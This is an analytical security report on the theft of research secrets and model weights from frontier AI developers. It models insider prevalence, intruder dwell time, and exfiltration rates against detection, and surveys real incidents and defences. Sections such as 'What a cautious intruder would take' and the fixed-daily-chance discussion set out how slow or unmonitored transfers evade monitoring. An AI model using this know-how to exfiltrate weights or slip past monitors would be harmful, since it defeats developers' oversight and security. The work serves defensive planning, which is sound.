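| Ding | Google | 11 months, discovered after 19 | His public talk in Beijing |
| Abouammo and Alzabarah | Twitter | About 11 months, with a gap | Reported tip from intelligence officials |
| Former colleagues at TSMC | TSMC | Up to 2 years | The company's monitoring |
| Chung | Rockwell and Boeing | Up to 27 years | Investigation of someone else |
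| Gong | Research company near Los Angeles | 4 weeks | Around the time he lost his job |

These cases can't give an average duration because, like the published network intrusions, they are only the ones that were found. Companies also look most closely at employees who are leaving, so they catch people like Gong more readily than someone who takes a little each month and stays.

The Twitter case also suggests measuring how long the handler has access, as well as how long each employee does. When one source left, the Saudi official already had another. Mahmood describes a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, who was recruiting people inside aviation companies from 2013 to 2018. If a developer catches one insider, the handler may still have another or recruit one.

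### The chance that at least one employee is compromised

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts rated human intelligence threats, such as bribery and planted employees, as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. However, the report's list of routes open even to the weakest attackers is narrower. It includes former employees and "social engineering" (tricking staff into giving access), but not bribery, blackmail or planting an agent.

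Each expert answered only yes or no when asked whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most experts thought the attack possible. The score is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed, and no evidence of how long the insider could keep supplying secrets.

To estimate how likely a developer is to have an insider, an analyst needs a rate. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of privileged staff at the leading American developer were actively leaking to China, rising to 1% in 2026. "Privileged" here means authorised to see more than a tenth of the most useful secrets of the past month. If *p* is the share of compromised staff and *n* is the number of privileged people, and each person's chance is independent of everyone else's, then

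chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 people has a 0.5% chance of being an insider, the chance that all of them are loyal is 0.995 to the power of 100, or 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one insider.

| Share compromised | 100 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.5% (Dean's assumption) | 39% | 63% | over 99% |
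| 1% | 63% | 87% | over 99% |

Dean expected about 2,000 people to have this access through 2026, then 200 and later 100 as AI took over more of the research and the company restricted access. In the table, an insider is more likely than not among 1,000 people, even at a fifth of Dean's rate. With 100 people, the likelihood depends almost entirely on the rate, which nobody knows.

The 0.5% figure has a weak basis. Dean calls it roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. That implies about five spies, but he neither names them nor explains how he chose the 1,000. Historians can name about five Soviet spies on the project, but one, David Greenglass, was a machinist. Counting only the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall would give 0.2%. The count of known spies may also be too low, because the public didn't learn about Oscar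 Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, until 2019.

Even a perfect count would describe only one wartime project. Several of its spies were communists who wanted to help a country then allied with the United States, while a rival today may have to rely more on money or threats. The Manhattan Project also vetted its staff for security, which AI companies have done much less. Dean also cites an anonymous poll of security professionals, some of whom thought a spy among 200 closely watched employees was plausible, but their answers are opinions about the same unknown number.

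The assumption that staff are compromised independently is also doubtful. If one insider recruits friends, compromised staff will be concentrated in fewer companies, and any given developer is less likely to have at least one than the table shows. But a determined state with no source at an important developer can keep trying until it gets one, making a source there more likely. For a leading developer, this second effect is probably stronger. I would therefore use 0.5% for planning at a company with 1,000 privileged staff, where the conclusion holds even if the figure is far off, but not for a small, well-vetted team.

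### What limits an insider

An insider sees only part of the company. The secrets the jury found Ding had stolen all concerned chips and data-centre software, which were close to his own work. An engineer on the data team may know how the developer cleans its training text but nothing about its reinforcement learning. Requests for files outside the job attract attention, so a careful insider makes few of them. A developer that divides access among its staff further limits what each insider can supply.

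Insiders also resign, change teams or lose their jobs in reorganisations, usually for reasons unrelated to spying. A former employee can still pass on what they remember and ask old colleagues questions, as the TSMC case shows, but those memories soon go out of date.

Many insiders may stop supplying secrets out of fear. An employee who risks prison has reason to take less, wait longer between deliveries or stop altogether after a security warning. A handler can respond with more money or with threats, but a frightened source is more likely to make mistakes or go to the authorities.

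Insiders are often slow to pass secrets to their handlers. Meeting in person is safer than sending files but may have to wait for a trip abroad. If the two meet every three months, a secret is on average six weeks old when the insider hands it over, and the rival has yet to try using it. This delay hardly matters for a training method that stays useful for years. But a human source is badly suited to copying each new model, both because of the delay and because terabytes of weights are much harder to carry out than a few pages of notes.

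A rough calculation can combine these limits by assuming that each year an insider has a 25% chance of leaving or losing the relevant access, and that those who keep it have a 20% chance of being discovered or giving up. Both figures are guesses. The share still supplying secrets would be 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, after one year and 36% after two. The median insider would last about 16 months.

The inputs are uncertain, so a reasonable range for the median time an insider can keep supplying secrets is one to two years, longer than the six months estimated for a hidden network intruder. On these figures, 36% of insiders would last two years, compared with 6% of intruders if their chance of discovery stayed the same every month, or about 13% if half of them were much better hidden than the rest.

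A rival with several insiders can expect much longer access. If it starts with five whose fates are independent, and recruits nobody new, the chance that at least one is still in place after two years is 89%. Their fates may not be independent, though, because investigators who catch one agent can find others through shared contacts, which is how they found Chung.

### Suspicion based on nationality

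Mahmood argues that unvetted foreign nationals create a "tremendous insider threat" at American AI companies. He cites an estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers at these companies earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He also cites a Chinese law that requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and reports of Chinese agents pressuring researchers abroad.

Critics object that this treats thousands of people as suspects because of where they were born. Chhabria raised a similar worry about the Ding prosecution in April 2025, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected a claim, though, that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

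Suspicion also drives away talent. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The United States made the same mistake in 1950, when it took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communism. It deported him five years later, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

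Supporters of stricter vetting can fairly reply that coercion is a real danger. A state can threaten an employee's parents only if it can reach them, so family abroad is relevant to the risk even when the employee is loyal. Ignoring this would expose the company and leave those employees without help.

But nationality is a poor test of who is a spy. Suppose five of 1,000 privileged staff are compromised, and all five are among the 380 with Chinese degrees. Excluding all 380 would remove 375 innocent people along with the five spies, and the company would lose more than a third of its researchers. A rival would then recruit from the rest. Hall and Greenglass were born in New York, and the defendant in a recent chip case was an Israeli working in Arizona (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*).

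Checks on conduct would have worked better in Ding's case. He had an undisclosed job offer and his own company, uploaded files to a personal account for months, and had someone else scan his badge. A developer can look for such signs in every employee with privileged access, whatever their nationality. It can also give staff a confidential way to report pressure from a foreign state and promise that they won't lose their jobs for doing so. An employee whose family is under threat may be the first to know that a rival is trying to recruit inside the company, but is unlikely to tell an employer that already treats them as a suspect.

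## Estimating the risk of detection when copying model weights

If a developer finishes a significant new model every three months, an intruder who stays hidden for two years has about eight to copy. The lag calculation assumes that the intruder gets all of them. But copying each model requires moving terabytes out of the network, which gives the developer another chance to detect the intruder.

Research secrets are far easier to move than model weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a secret can be "just a couple lines of code". The two-terabyte model in Dean's comparison is about two billion times larger than a month's important secrets, which take up about a kilobyte. Over a connection of 10 megabits a second, a kilobyte takes less than a thousandth of a second to transfer and a gigabyte of code and documents takes about 13 minutes,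 while the model takes weeks.

### How long a copy takes

The length of a transfer depends on the size of the file and how fast the intruder can send it:

transfer time = size / usable rate

The usable rate is what the intruder can send without hitting a limit or setting off an alarm, which may be a small fraction of the connection's capacity. At 10 megabits a second, the intruder moves 108 gigabytes a day, so 2 terabytes take about 19 days and 10 terabytes about 93. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes model weights as "multi-terabyte" without giving an exact size, so either size could be realistic.

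Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, used a simple formula to turn transfer time into a probability. If *p* is the chance that the developer detects the copying on any one day, and the transfer takes *d* days, then

chance of finishing unseen = (1 − p)ᵈ

With a 1% daily chance of detection, the intruder has an 83% chance of copying the 2-terabyte model undetected and a 39% chance of copying the 10-terabyte one. The formula counts a partial copy as a failure because part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The chance of copying three 10-terabyte models in a row undetected is 39% × 39% × 39%, or about 6%.

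| Usable rate (megabits a second) | Time for 2 TB | 2 TB copied unseen | Time for 10 TB | 10 TB copied unseen | Three 10 TB models copied unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 days | 16% | 2.5 years | under 1% | under 1% |
| 10 | 19 days | 83% | 93 days | 39% | 6% |
| 100 | 2 days | 98% | 9 days | 91% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 4 hours | over 99% | 22 hours | 99% | 97% |

The rate of 10 megabits a second is an assumption. The Chinese army unit that took 6.5 terabytes from one victim over ten months averaged about 2 megabits a second. At that pace, copying a 10-terabyte model would take 15 months, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

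Slow copying hurts the rival even if the developer never notices. A 93-day transfer takes longer than the two-month absorption delay in the lag calculation. If the rival then needs another month to get the model running, the total delay is four months, and copying every model loses more than half its value.

The 1% daily chance of detection is also a guess, since no developer has published such a figure. The six-month median dwell time estimated earlier for a hidden intruder corresponds to a daily chance of about 0.4%, so the example assumes that copying makes the intruder about two and a half times as likely to be caught on a given day. If the chance were 0.1% a day, the intruder would finish one 10-terabyte copy 91% of the time and three in a row 76% of the time. At 5% a day, the intruder would finish one copy about 1% of the time.

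### Why a fixed daily chance is too simple

Brown and colleagues fixed the daily chance of detection "for simplicity", but in practice it depends partly on how fast the intruder copies. If halving the rate also halves the daily risk, speed makes almost no difference to the total chance of detection. At 5 megabits a second and a 0.5% daily risk of detection, a 10-terabyte copy takes 185 days and still succeeds about 40% of the time. But if alarms go off only above a certain rate, a slower transfer is less likely to be detected. Developers can make slow transfers easier to detect by adding up what each system sends over weeks and months, as well as watching for sudden peaks.

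The risk of detection isn't independent from day to day either, because a developer's monitoring may miss one route entirely and cover another very well. If there is a 39% chance that nobody is watching the route the intruder uses, and detection is otherwise certain and immediate, the intruder gets the first 10-terabyte model 39% of the time, as before. But the chance of getting all three models is also 39%, because a route that nobody is watching is safe for every copy. The 6% figure therefore applies only to a developer whose monitoring has no lasting gaps.

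A 2026 incident at Anthropic seems to fit a blind spot in monitoring better than a steady daily risk of detection. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Nobody took weights or entered the company's core networks.

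A monitor can also fail silently. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors who gave feedback on its models. It also disabled the log of what the filters would have flagged, rud.is reported. If a monitor on weight transfers failed the same way, the security team would see nothing unusual.

A developer can estimate its detection rate by testing it. Staff could send dummy files the size of a model out of the network on random days, by different routes, and count how many the security team catches. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company uses simulated attacks to find gaps in its controls, but it gives no success rates.

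### Limits on outbound data

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls, including limits on outbound data. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that these limits restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. A thief has to either copy the weights slowly or exceed the normal flow of traffic, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusual.

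Anthropic called these first limits "preliminary". It expected to lower them until an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the network. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made copying slower and easier to detect. Anthropic also benefited from setting the limits because it had to find out where its data was going.

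A company that sells access to a model can't set the limit very low, because its servers have to send answers to customers. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day needs about 93 megabits a second on average, and more at busy times. Taking all of that capacity would cut off the customers and soon attract attention, but a thief who could use a tenth of it unnoticed would have about 9 megabits a second, close to the rate in the example.

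Training and research systems have no customers to serve, so their limits can be tighter. Dean thought restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres was the main obstacle to protecting weights at SL3. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a step towards such restrictions. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its riskier research from the internet so that compromising one system would not be enough to open a route out.

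OpenAI intended the barriers to contain its own AI models, but they would also obstruct a human intruder. OpenAI reported that they were very expensive and delayed its research. In August 2026, a significant number of projects were still on hold until they met the new standard.

A slower connection also gives the defender more time to respond. When OpenAI's monitoring flags worrying behaviour by an AI model, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If a theft took an hour to stop, an intruder sending 10 megabits a second would have copied 4.5 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of a 10-terabyte model. At 10 gigabits a second, the intruder would have copied almost half of it.

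Large model weights are harder to copy without being detected, but this protection may not last. Dean expected frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as developers found more efficient designs. Brown and colleagues' research suggests that a thief could make weights much smaller for transfer, which would make bandwidth limits less effective.

### Monitoring access and reducing the number of copies

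Checks on who accesses the weights work regardless of the file's size. To get access at Anthropic, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists similar measures for unreleased weights, including approval by several people, continuous monitoring and detailed logs.

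These checks add a risk of detection to each copy, however quickly the intruder makes it. If every request for access has a 20% chance of exposing the intruder, three requests go unnoticed only 51% of the time. At 1,000 megabits a second, this lowers the chance of copying three 10-terabyte models from 97% to 50%. However, an intruder who controls a machine that already runs the model may not need to request access, so the developer has to monitor those machines too.

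Storing weights in fewer places leaves fewer machines to watch. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the SL5 standard, said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers. He expected them to move toward keeping weights only in data centres. By February 2026 Anthropic had technical controls to stop anyone from saving weights outside approved storage.

But commercial growth adds new locations from which weights can be copied. Anthropic's February report lists its main models as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. According to rud.is, the company said in its August report that it expected its exposure to increase as it added computing capacity from suppliers with uneven security. If the daily chance of detection is 1% at three sites and 0.1% at a fourth, an intruder who can reach the fourth will prefer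 to copy from there, so better monitoring at the other three makes little difference.

No public evidence shows how often any of these measures would stop a state. In the safety policies reviewed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers promise to protect more dangerous models' weights against more sophisticated thieves. But Anthropic said in its February report that its protections aren't designed to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders with continuing access to systems that process weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic repeated this in its August report and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

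In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes to test how much such networks would slow its work. It also planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. This could help catch an intruder who reads research documents without accessing the weights.

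### What a cautious intruder would take

An intruder caught copying one model also loses the chance to take anything later. At the estimated median dwell time of six months, an intruder who only reads research documents has a 70% chance of remaining undetected for 93 days. Spending those days copying a 10-terabyte model at 10 megabits a second lowers that chance to 39%. Copying therefore gives the intruder a 39% chance of getting the model, but reduces the chance of remaining undetected by 31 percentage points. On these numbers, copying makes sense only if the model is worth at least four-fifths as much as everything else the intruder still expects to collect.

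For a 2-terabyte model at the same rate, it would need to be worth only about an eighth as much. Patience therefore makes the most sense when files are large and outbound limits are low. If the developer has left a fast connection unmonitored, even a cautious intruder has little reason not to copy every model.

At a developer with effective limits on outbound data, a cautious intruder would take research secrets continuously but weights rarely. It would risk a large transfer only for an especially valuable model, such as an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. But if it expected to lose its access soon, it might copy whatever it could, because detection would then matter little. A developer that has found an intruder should therefore tighten its outbound limits before doing anything the intruder is likely to notice.

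A government that badly wants a particular model may accept losing its access to the developer's network to get it, and the intelligence officers running the operation may have no say in that decision. But a developer that watches only for large transfers could fail for years to notice a cautious intruder stealing its research secrets a few kilobytes at a time.

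## Judging which scenario is likelier

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have emerged since. Intruders have broken into several AI developers' systems, but in the known cases they took messages, code or passwords.

### Known intrusions at AI developers

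In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker took details of how OpenAI designed its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

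In late 2023, Russian state hackers stole executives' emails from Microsoft, which develops AI and hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft found the intrusion in January 2024. In March it said that, even after this discovery, the hackers had used passwords and keys from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories.

The clearest known attempt by a Chinese group to breach an AI developer is SweetSpecter's phishing campaign against OpenAI. According to Mahmood, the group had been emailing OpenAI's employees since at least 2024. OpenAI said it had blocked the emails sent to work accounts.

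Several more cases came to light in 2026. The Next Web reported that the contractors who got unauthorised access to Anthropic's models could query Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks.

In May, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in dozens of software packages used worldwide. The code infected two OpenAI employees' computers and stole passwords and keys from internal code repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI said the attack had not compromised any intellectual property or production systems, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026).

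The same campaign reached Mistral AI, a French developer. TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's repositories for roughly $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The files totaled about 5 gigabytes and included code for training and fine-tuning models. Mistral confirmed that the attack had contaminated one of its software kits but said its core systems were unaffected. When the files first went on sale, no public evidence showed they were genuine, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. If the files were genuine, any state could have bought a developer's training code without breaking in.

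In September, security researchers from Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in under 72 hours with help from Anthropic's Claude and received a $6,500 reward, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les chercheurs de Hacktron AI ont utilisé Claude pour pirater OpenAI*. The break-in shows that a small team can get in quickly, but not that the team could have stayed hidden or copied a model.

Only the Microsoft and SweetSpecter cases involve hackers linked to a state, and the judge in Linwei Ding's case found no proof that he meant to help the Chinese government. The list leans towards criminals and amateurs because they advertise what they steal or get caught, whereas intelligence services try to avoid both.

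### How little the absence of reports shows

The public might not hear of a theft even if the developer noticed it. OpenAI's forum breach stayed secret for more than a year. Mahmood also cites reports that AI companies discouraged their security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would treat any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If such rules became law, an absence of reports would be stronger evidence that no theft had occurred, though only for thefts that developers would detect.

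How much an analyst should infer from the absence of public reports depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that the public would hear of one such theft in five. Hearing of none lowers the estimate only to 44%. If the public would hear of four in five, the estimate falls to 17%. RAND's experts believed that most state attacks never become public, so the first assumption is closer to the truth.

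The lack of public reports is somewhat stronger evidence against frequent theft than against a single theft. If each theft has a 5% chance of becoming public, a single theft has a 95% chance of staying secret, but the chance that 20 thefts all stay secret is only 36%.

The performance of Chinese models also bears on which scenario is likelier. In the lag calculation, a rival that copied every new model would trail the developer's internal models by 3.5 months on average. Anthropic's best unreleased model was nearly three months ahead of its best product, so a Chinese company selling such copies would be almost level with the American products on sale. Chinese models have instead trailed those products by seven months on average, or perhaps four months recently.

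A Chinese company is therefore unlikely to be copying every American model and selling the results. A government could still be secretly using stolen models for intelligence work or research, where outsiders can't test them. A flow of research secrets is much harder to rule out. In the earlier example, it reduced the lag to five months, which is within the range analysts have measured. Distillation could also explain a lag of that length.

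### What the threat assessments rest on

Mahmood cites the US intelligence community's 2026 assessment for the claim that China wants to dominate AI by 2030 but lacks the means. That gives China a motive to steal, but it isn't evidence of a theft.

The best evidence on opportunity concerns the developers' defences. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, which isn't meant to stop states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that neither had fully reached SL3. Anthropic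 has itself said that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers.

The security professionals Dean polled at workshops were in strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Their forecast is about one theft, though, and doesn't cover whether the thief could repeat it.

Mahmood describes 2025 interviews by Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, in which AI lab employees joked that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably watching everything it did. Insiders reportedly believed that states regularly stole frontier weights. Employees know how loose their company's controls are, so their views are good evidence that theft would be easy. But most of them cannot know what a foreign intelligence service has taken, and Mahmood's account doesn't mention any specific theft.

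Marc Andreessen's claim about "nightly downloads" is weaker still. In the post, which Situational Awareness quotes, he calls it "my own assumption". He reasoned that Chinese agents could easily get in, for example by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops, and concluded that they already had. Dean also thought that a $5,000 bribe to a cleaner might buy important insights. Both may be right about how easy it would be, but neither offers evidence that anyone has done it.

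Some warnings also overstate what a thief would gain. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. The measured American lead is currently less than a year, so a theft can't erase more than that. The warning would make more sense if the lead grew, or if the stolen model could automate AI research.

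There is good evidence that China has a motive to steal model weights and that a capable state could break into an AI developer's networks. The evidence that anyone has taken weights is much weaker, and nobody has published evidence of a rival copying one model after another.

### Why *AI 2027* has only one theft of weights

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China steals the weights of a model called Agent-2 but fails to steal its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. In an online comment, one reader called this naive, arguing that China already had insiders who knew the American company's systems and understood how it had built its models. The reader saw no reason why China could copy the weights only once or twice, and added that China could also train its own models on the outputs of the American ones.

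One of the scenario's authors agreed that a second theft was very plausible and called the choice a toss-up. The authors settled on a single theft mainly for two reasons. After the first theft, the company and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another one harder and slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it would gain too little from a second theft to justify the extra time and effort.

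Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on a draft of the scenario but did not co-write it, pointed to its limits on outbound data. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, and the company closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so copying the model would take more than three months. The scenario doesn't treat these limits as complete protection against a top-priority state operation, but it assumes that American intelligence would learn in advance if China were preparing one.

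Greenblatt thought that China would probably have stolen full weights again, and that a single theft was plausible but less likely. He had lost some confidence in limits on outbound data because developers were building smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might be able to compress the weights further than he had expected. He also expected China to steal the results of the later training stages again. In the scenario, only three main models exist before the company becomes very secure in December 2027, so even two thefts would give China most of them.

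The lag formula supports the argument under its own assumptions. If a copy takes more than three months to get out and China is only two or three months behind, the stolen model is out of date when it arrives. But China stays that close in the scenario partly because Agent-2 speeds up its research. A rival seven months behind would still gain three months from a copy that took four months to put into use.

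The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long it takes to copy a model out. Greenblatt's objection is strong here, because a 2-terabyte model can be copied out in a fifth of the time a 10-terabyte one needs. The argument matters less for research secrets, which the authors already assume leak continuously. In Dean's forecast, China keeps one compromised employee in place until August 2027, six months after the only theft of weights.

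### The lag calculation with measured durations

The earlier total of 84 lag-months depends on two years of unbroken access, which is longer than most intruders are likely to last. The table instead uses two durations that Mandiant measured: a median of about four months for espionage cases, and an average of about 13 months for intruders who used BRICKSTORM. It assumes that the rival copies one model on its first day of access and another every three months.

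| Access | Models copied | Copies never improved | Rival keeps learning | Research secrets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft | 1 | 12.5 | 34 | – |
| 4 months | 2 | 23 | 45 | 10 |
| 13 months | 5 | 54.5 | 77 | 27 |
| 24 months | 8 | 84 | 98 | 38 |

All figures are lag-months avoided over two years, including gains that remain after access ends. The last column uses the earlier assumption that reading secrets raises the rival's catch-up rate from 1/7 to 1/5. It is comparable with the column to its left because the rival learns from the developer in both.

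Four months of access is worth about twice as much as one theft if the rival can't improve its copies, but only about a third more if it can. The two scenarios differ greatly only when access lasts a year or more.

These figures still hold only if the intruder can reach the weights and copying adds no risk. At the estimated median dwell time of six months, an intruder would on average be in place for about three new models in two years, worth 36 lag-months if it never improved them. If copying at 10 megabits a second raises the daily chance of detection to 1%, the intruder gets about two 2-terabyte models on average, worth 25 lag-months. If the models are 10 terabytes, it gets 0.6 on average, and gets them so late that they are worth only 3 lag-months.

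Secrets are small, so stealing them doesn't require anyone to move a large file. An insider who lasts 16 months, the median in the earlier estimate, would save the rival about 32 lag-months. That is almost as much as the rival would save by stealing one model and continuing to improve it. The result depends on the assumed rise in the catch-up rate, which nobody has measured.

### Four cases and how likely they are

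The table gives rough probabilities for a leading American developer over the next two years, counting any access a rival already has. The rows don't overlap. A flow of secrets counts as lasting if it continues for at least a year.

| Case | Probability | Lag-months avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting flow of secrets, no theft of weights | 45% | about 32 |
| Lasting flow of secrets, with one or two thefts of weights | 20% | about 57 |
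| Repeated thefts of weights (three or more models) | 10% | 57 to 98 |
| One theft of weights, no lasting flow of secrets | 5% | 34 |
| None of these | 20% | 0 |

**A lasting flow of secrets** is the most likely scenario. If each of 1,000 privileged staff has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and 60% of compromised insiders stay active for a year, there is a 45% chance that at least one supplies secrets for that long. The chance rises to 70% if the individual risk is 0.2%, and to 95% at Dean's 0.5%. A network intruder could also supply secrets, and if the median time to detection is six months, about a quarter of intruders would stay hidden for a year. Some sources would supply little of value, so the total chance of a lasting flow in the table, with or without stolen weights, is about three in four.

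The probability of weight theft depends on whether a rival can reach the systems that hold the weights. These estimates assume a 50% chance that it does so in the next two years, a guess based on the developers' security levels. With 2-terabyte models and the same 1% daily risk while copying, the chance of at least one theft is 42%, and the chance of three or more is 17%. With 10-terabyte models, the chances are 20% and 3%. A lasting gap in the developer's monitoring would raise the chance of repeated theft. The table uses 35% for at least one theft and 10% for three or more.

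A rival that gets a model will most likely do so by stealing secrets continuously and weights occasionally. An intruder who can reach the weights can usually read the research too, and those secrets would help the rival improve its stolen copy. The figure of 57 lag-months is based on 16 months of stolen secrets and one model copied at the start. Copying the model later would leave less time to benefit from it within the two years.

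Repeated thefts of weights would harm the developer most, and they are possible at today's security levels. But the intruder would have to keep access to the weights through several model changes and avoid detection during each transfer.

**A single theft of weights alone** is the least likely case because it requires a rival that can steal a frontier model but has no lasting source of research secrets. This could happen if the developer caught the intruder the first time it copied the weights and the rival had no insider. It could also happen if a criminal stole the weights and sold them to a state.

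A rival is more likely to get one or two models than a long series of them, but more likely than not to have a lasting source of research secrets. The ranking of the cases is more reliable than the percentages. If a rival had only a 25% chance of reaching the weights, the three cases with stolen weights would become about half as likely, but a flow of secrets alone would still be the most likely case.

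### What would change the ranking

A confirmed case would change the estimate more than another report of weak security. If a developer found an intruder who had already copied three models, or a defector described a rival secretly running American models, repeated theft would look much more likely. If a thorough search of several developers' networks and logs found no intruders, the estimates for both repeated model theft and theft of secrets should fall, though the search could miss insiders who memorize secrets.

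Repeated theft would become more likely if files were smaller, and less likely if developers had better limits on outbound data. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that Anthropic began in April, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default. If these measures work as intended, repeated theft from Anthropic should be harder than the table assumes. They offer less protection against an employee who explains a training method to a rival in person.

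Developers are also keeping some of their best models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2. A rival can't distil a model that it can't use as a customer, so such decisions give it more reason to steal weights. Government restrictions on access can have the same effect. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a US order in June that required Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone.

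AI is making intrusion cheaper, which could turn single thefts into repeated ones. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one AI attempt to attack a simulated company network at about £65, though no public model completed the attack. By July, the leading American models could complete a different simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven out of ten attempts.

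If attempts are that cheap, a state that loses its access can try again almost immediately. But the NCSC also found the models' attacks fairly easy to detect, so AI might help a rival break in more often but not stay longer. That would favour repeated short thefts over persistent compromise, at least until the models get better at avoiding detection.

If AI takes over more of the research, a flow of secrets through insiders could become less likely. If the number of privileged staff fell from 2,000 to 100, as Dean expected, the chance of having at least one compromised insider who lasts a year would fall from about 91% to 11%, at a compromise rate of 0.2%. But stealing the model's weights would become more valuable, because the model would be doing more of the work that researchers do now. A developer that expects to reach that point within two years should give repeated theft of weights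 more attention than the 10% in the table suggests.

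## Limiting what an undetected intruder can collect

On the estimates above, a leading AI developer has about a 75% chance of losing research secrets to a rival for a year or more, and it may never find the source. Its security team therefore has to plan for an intruder or insider it can't see, which security specialists call "assuming breach". The team assumes that someone hostile already has a working account and tries to minimize what that account can access.

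Rose's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, applies the same idea to networks. A company with an older network trusts anyone who has got inside it. Under zero trust, the company protects each file store, service and account separately, and gives no special treatment to connections from inside the building.

### Dividing what each account can reach

A developer has to first rank what it holds by how much a rival would gain from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", with tighter limits on techniques that work on many models or stay useful for years. Records of failed experiments may deserve a high rank too.

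The developer can then divide access by project. Each project has a list of named people who may see its material, and the login system enforces the list. In several BRICKSTORM cases, intruders used legitimate accounts to download whole code repositories. An account limited to one project would have given them only that project's code.

Research, training and customer service should also run on separate systems. Customer-facing servers must accept internet traffic, which makes them a likely place for a break-in, so they should have no route to research code. Most researchers' computers don't need a direct route to the weights.

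Logs record who opened which files, but they are useful only if someone reads them. Google had a record of Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months before its investigators looked at it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for suspicious patterns, such as one person repeatedly copying files from several projects into the same place.

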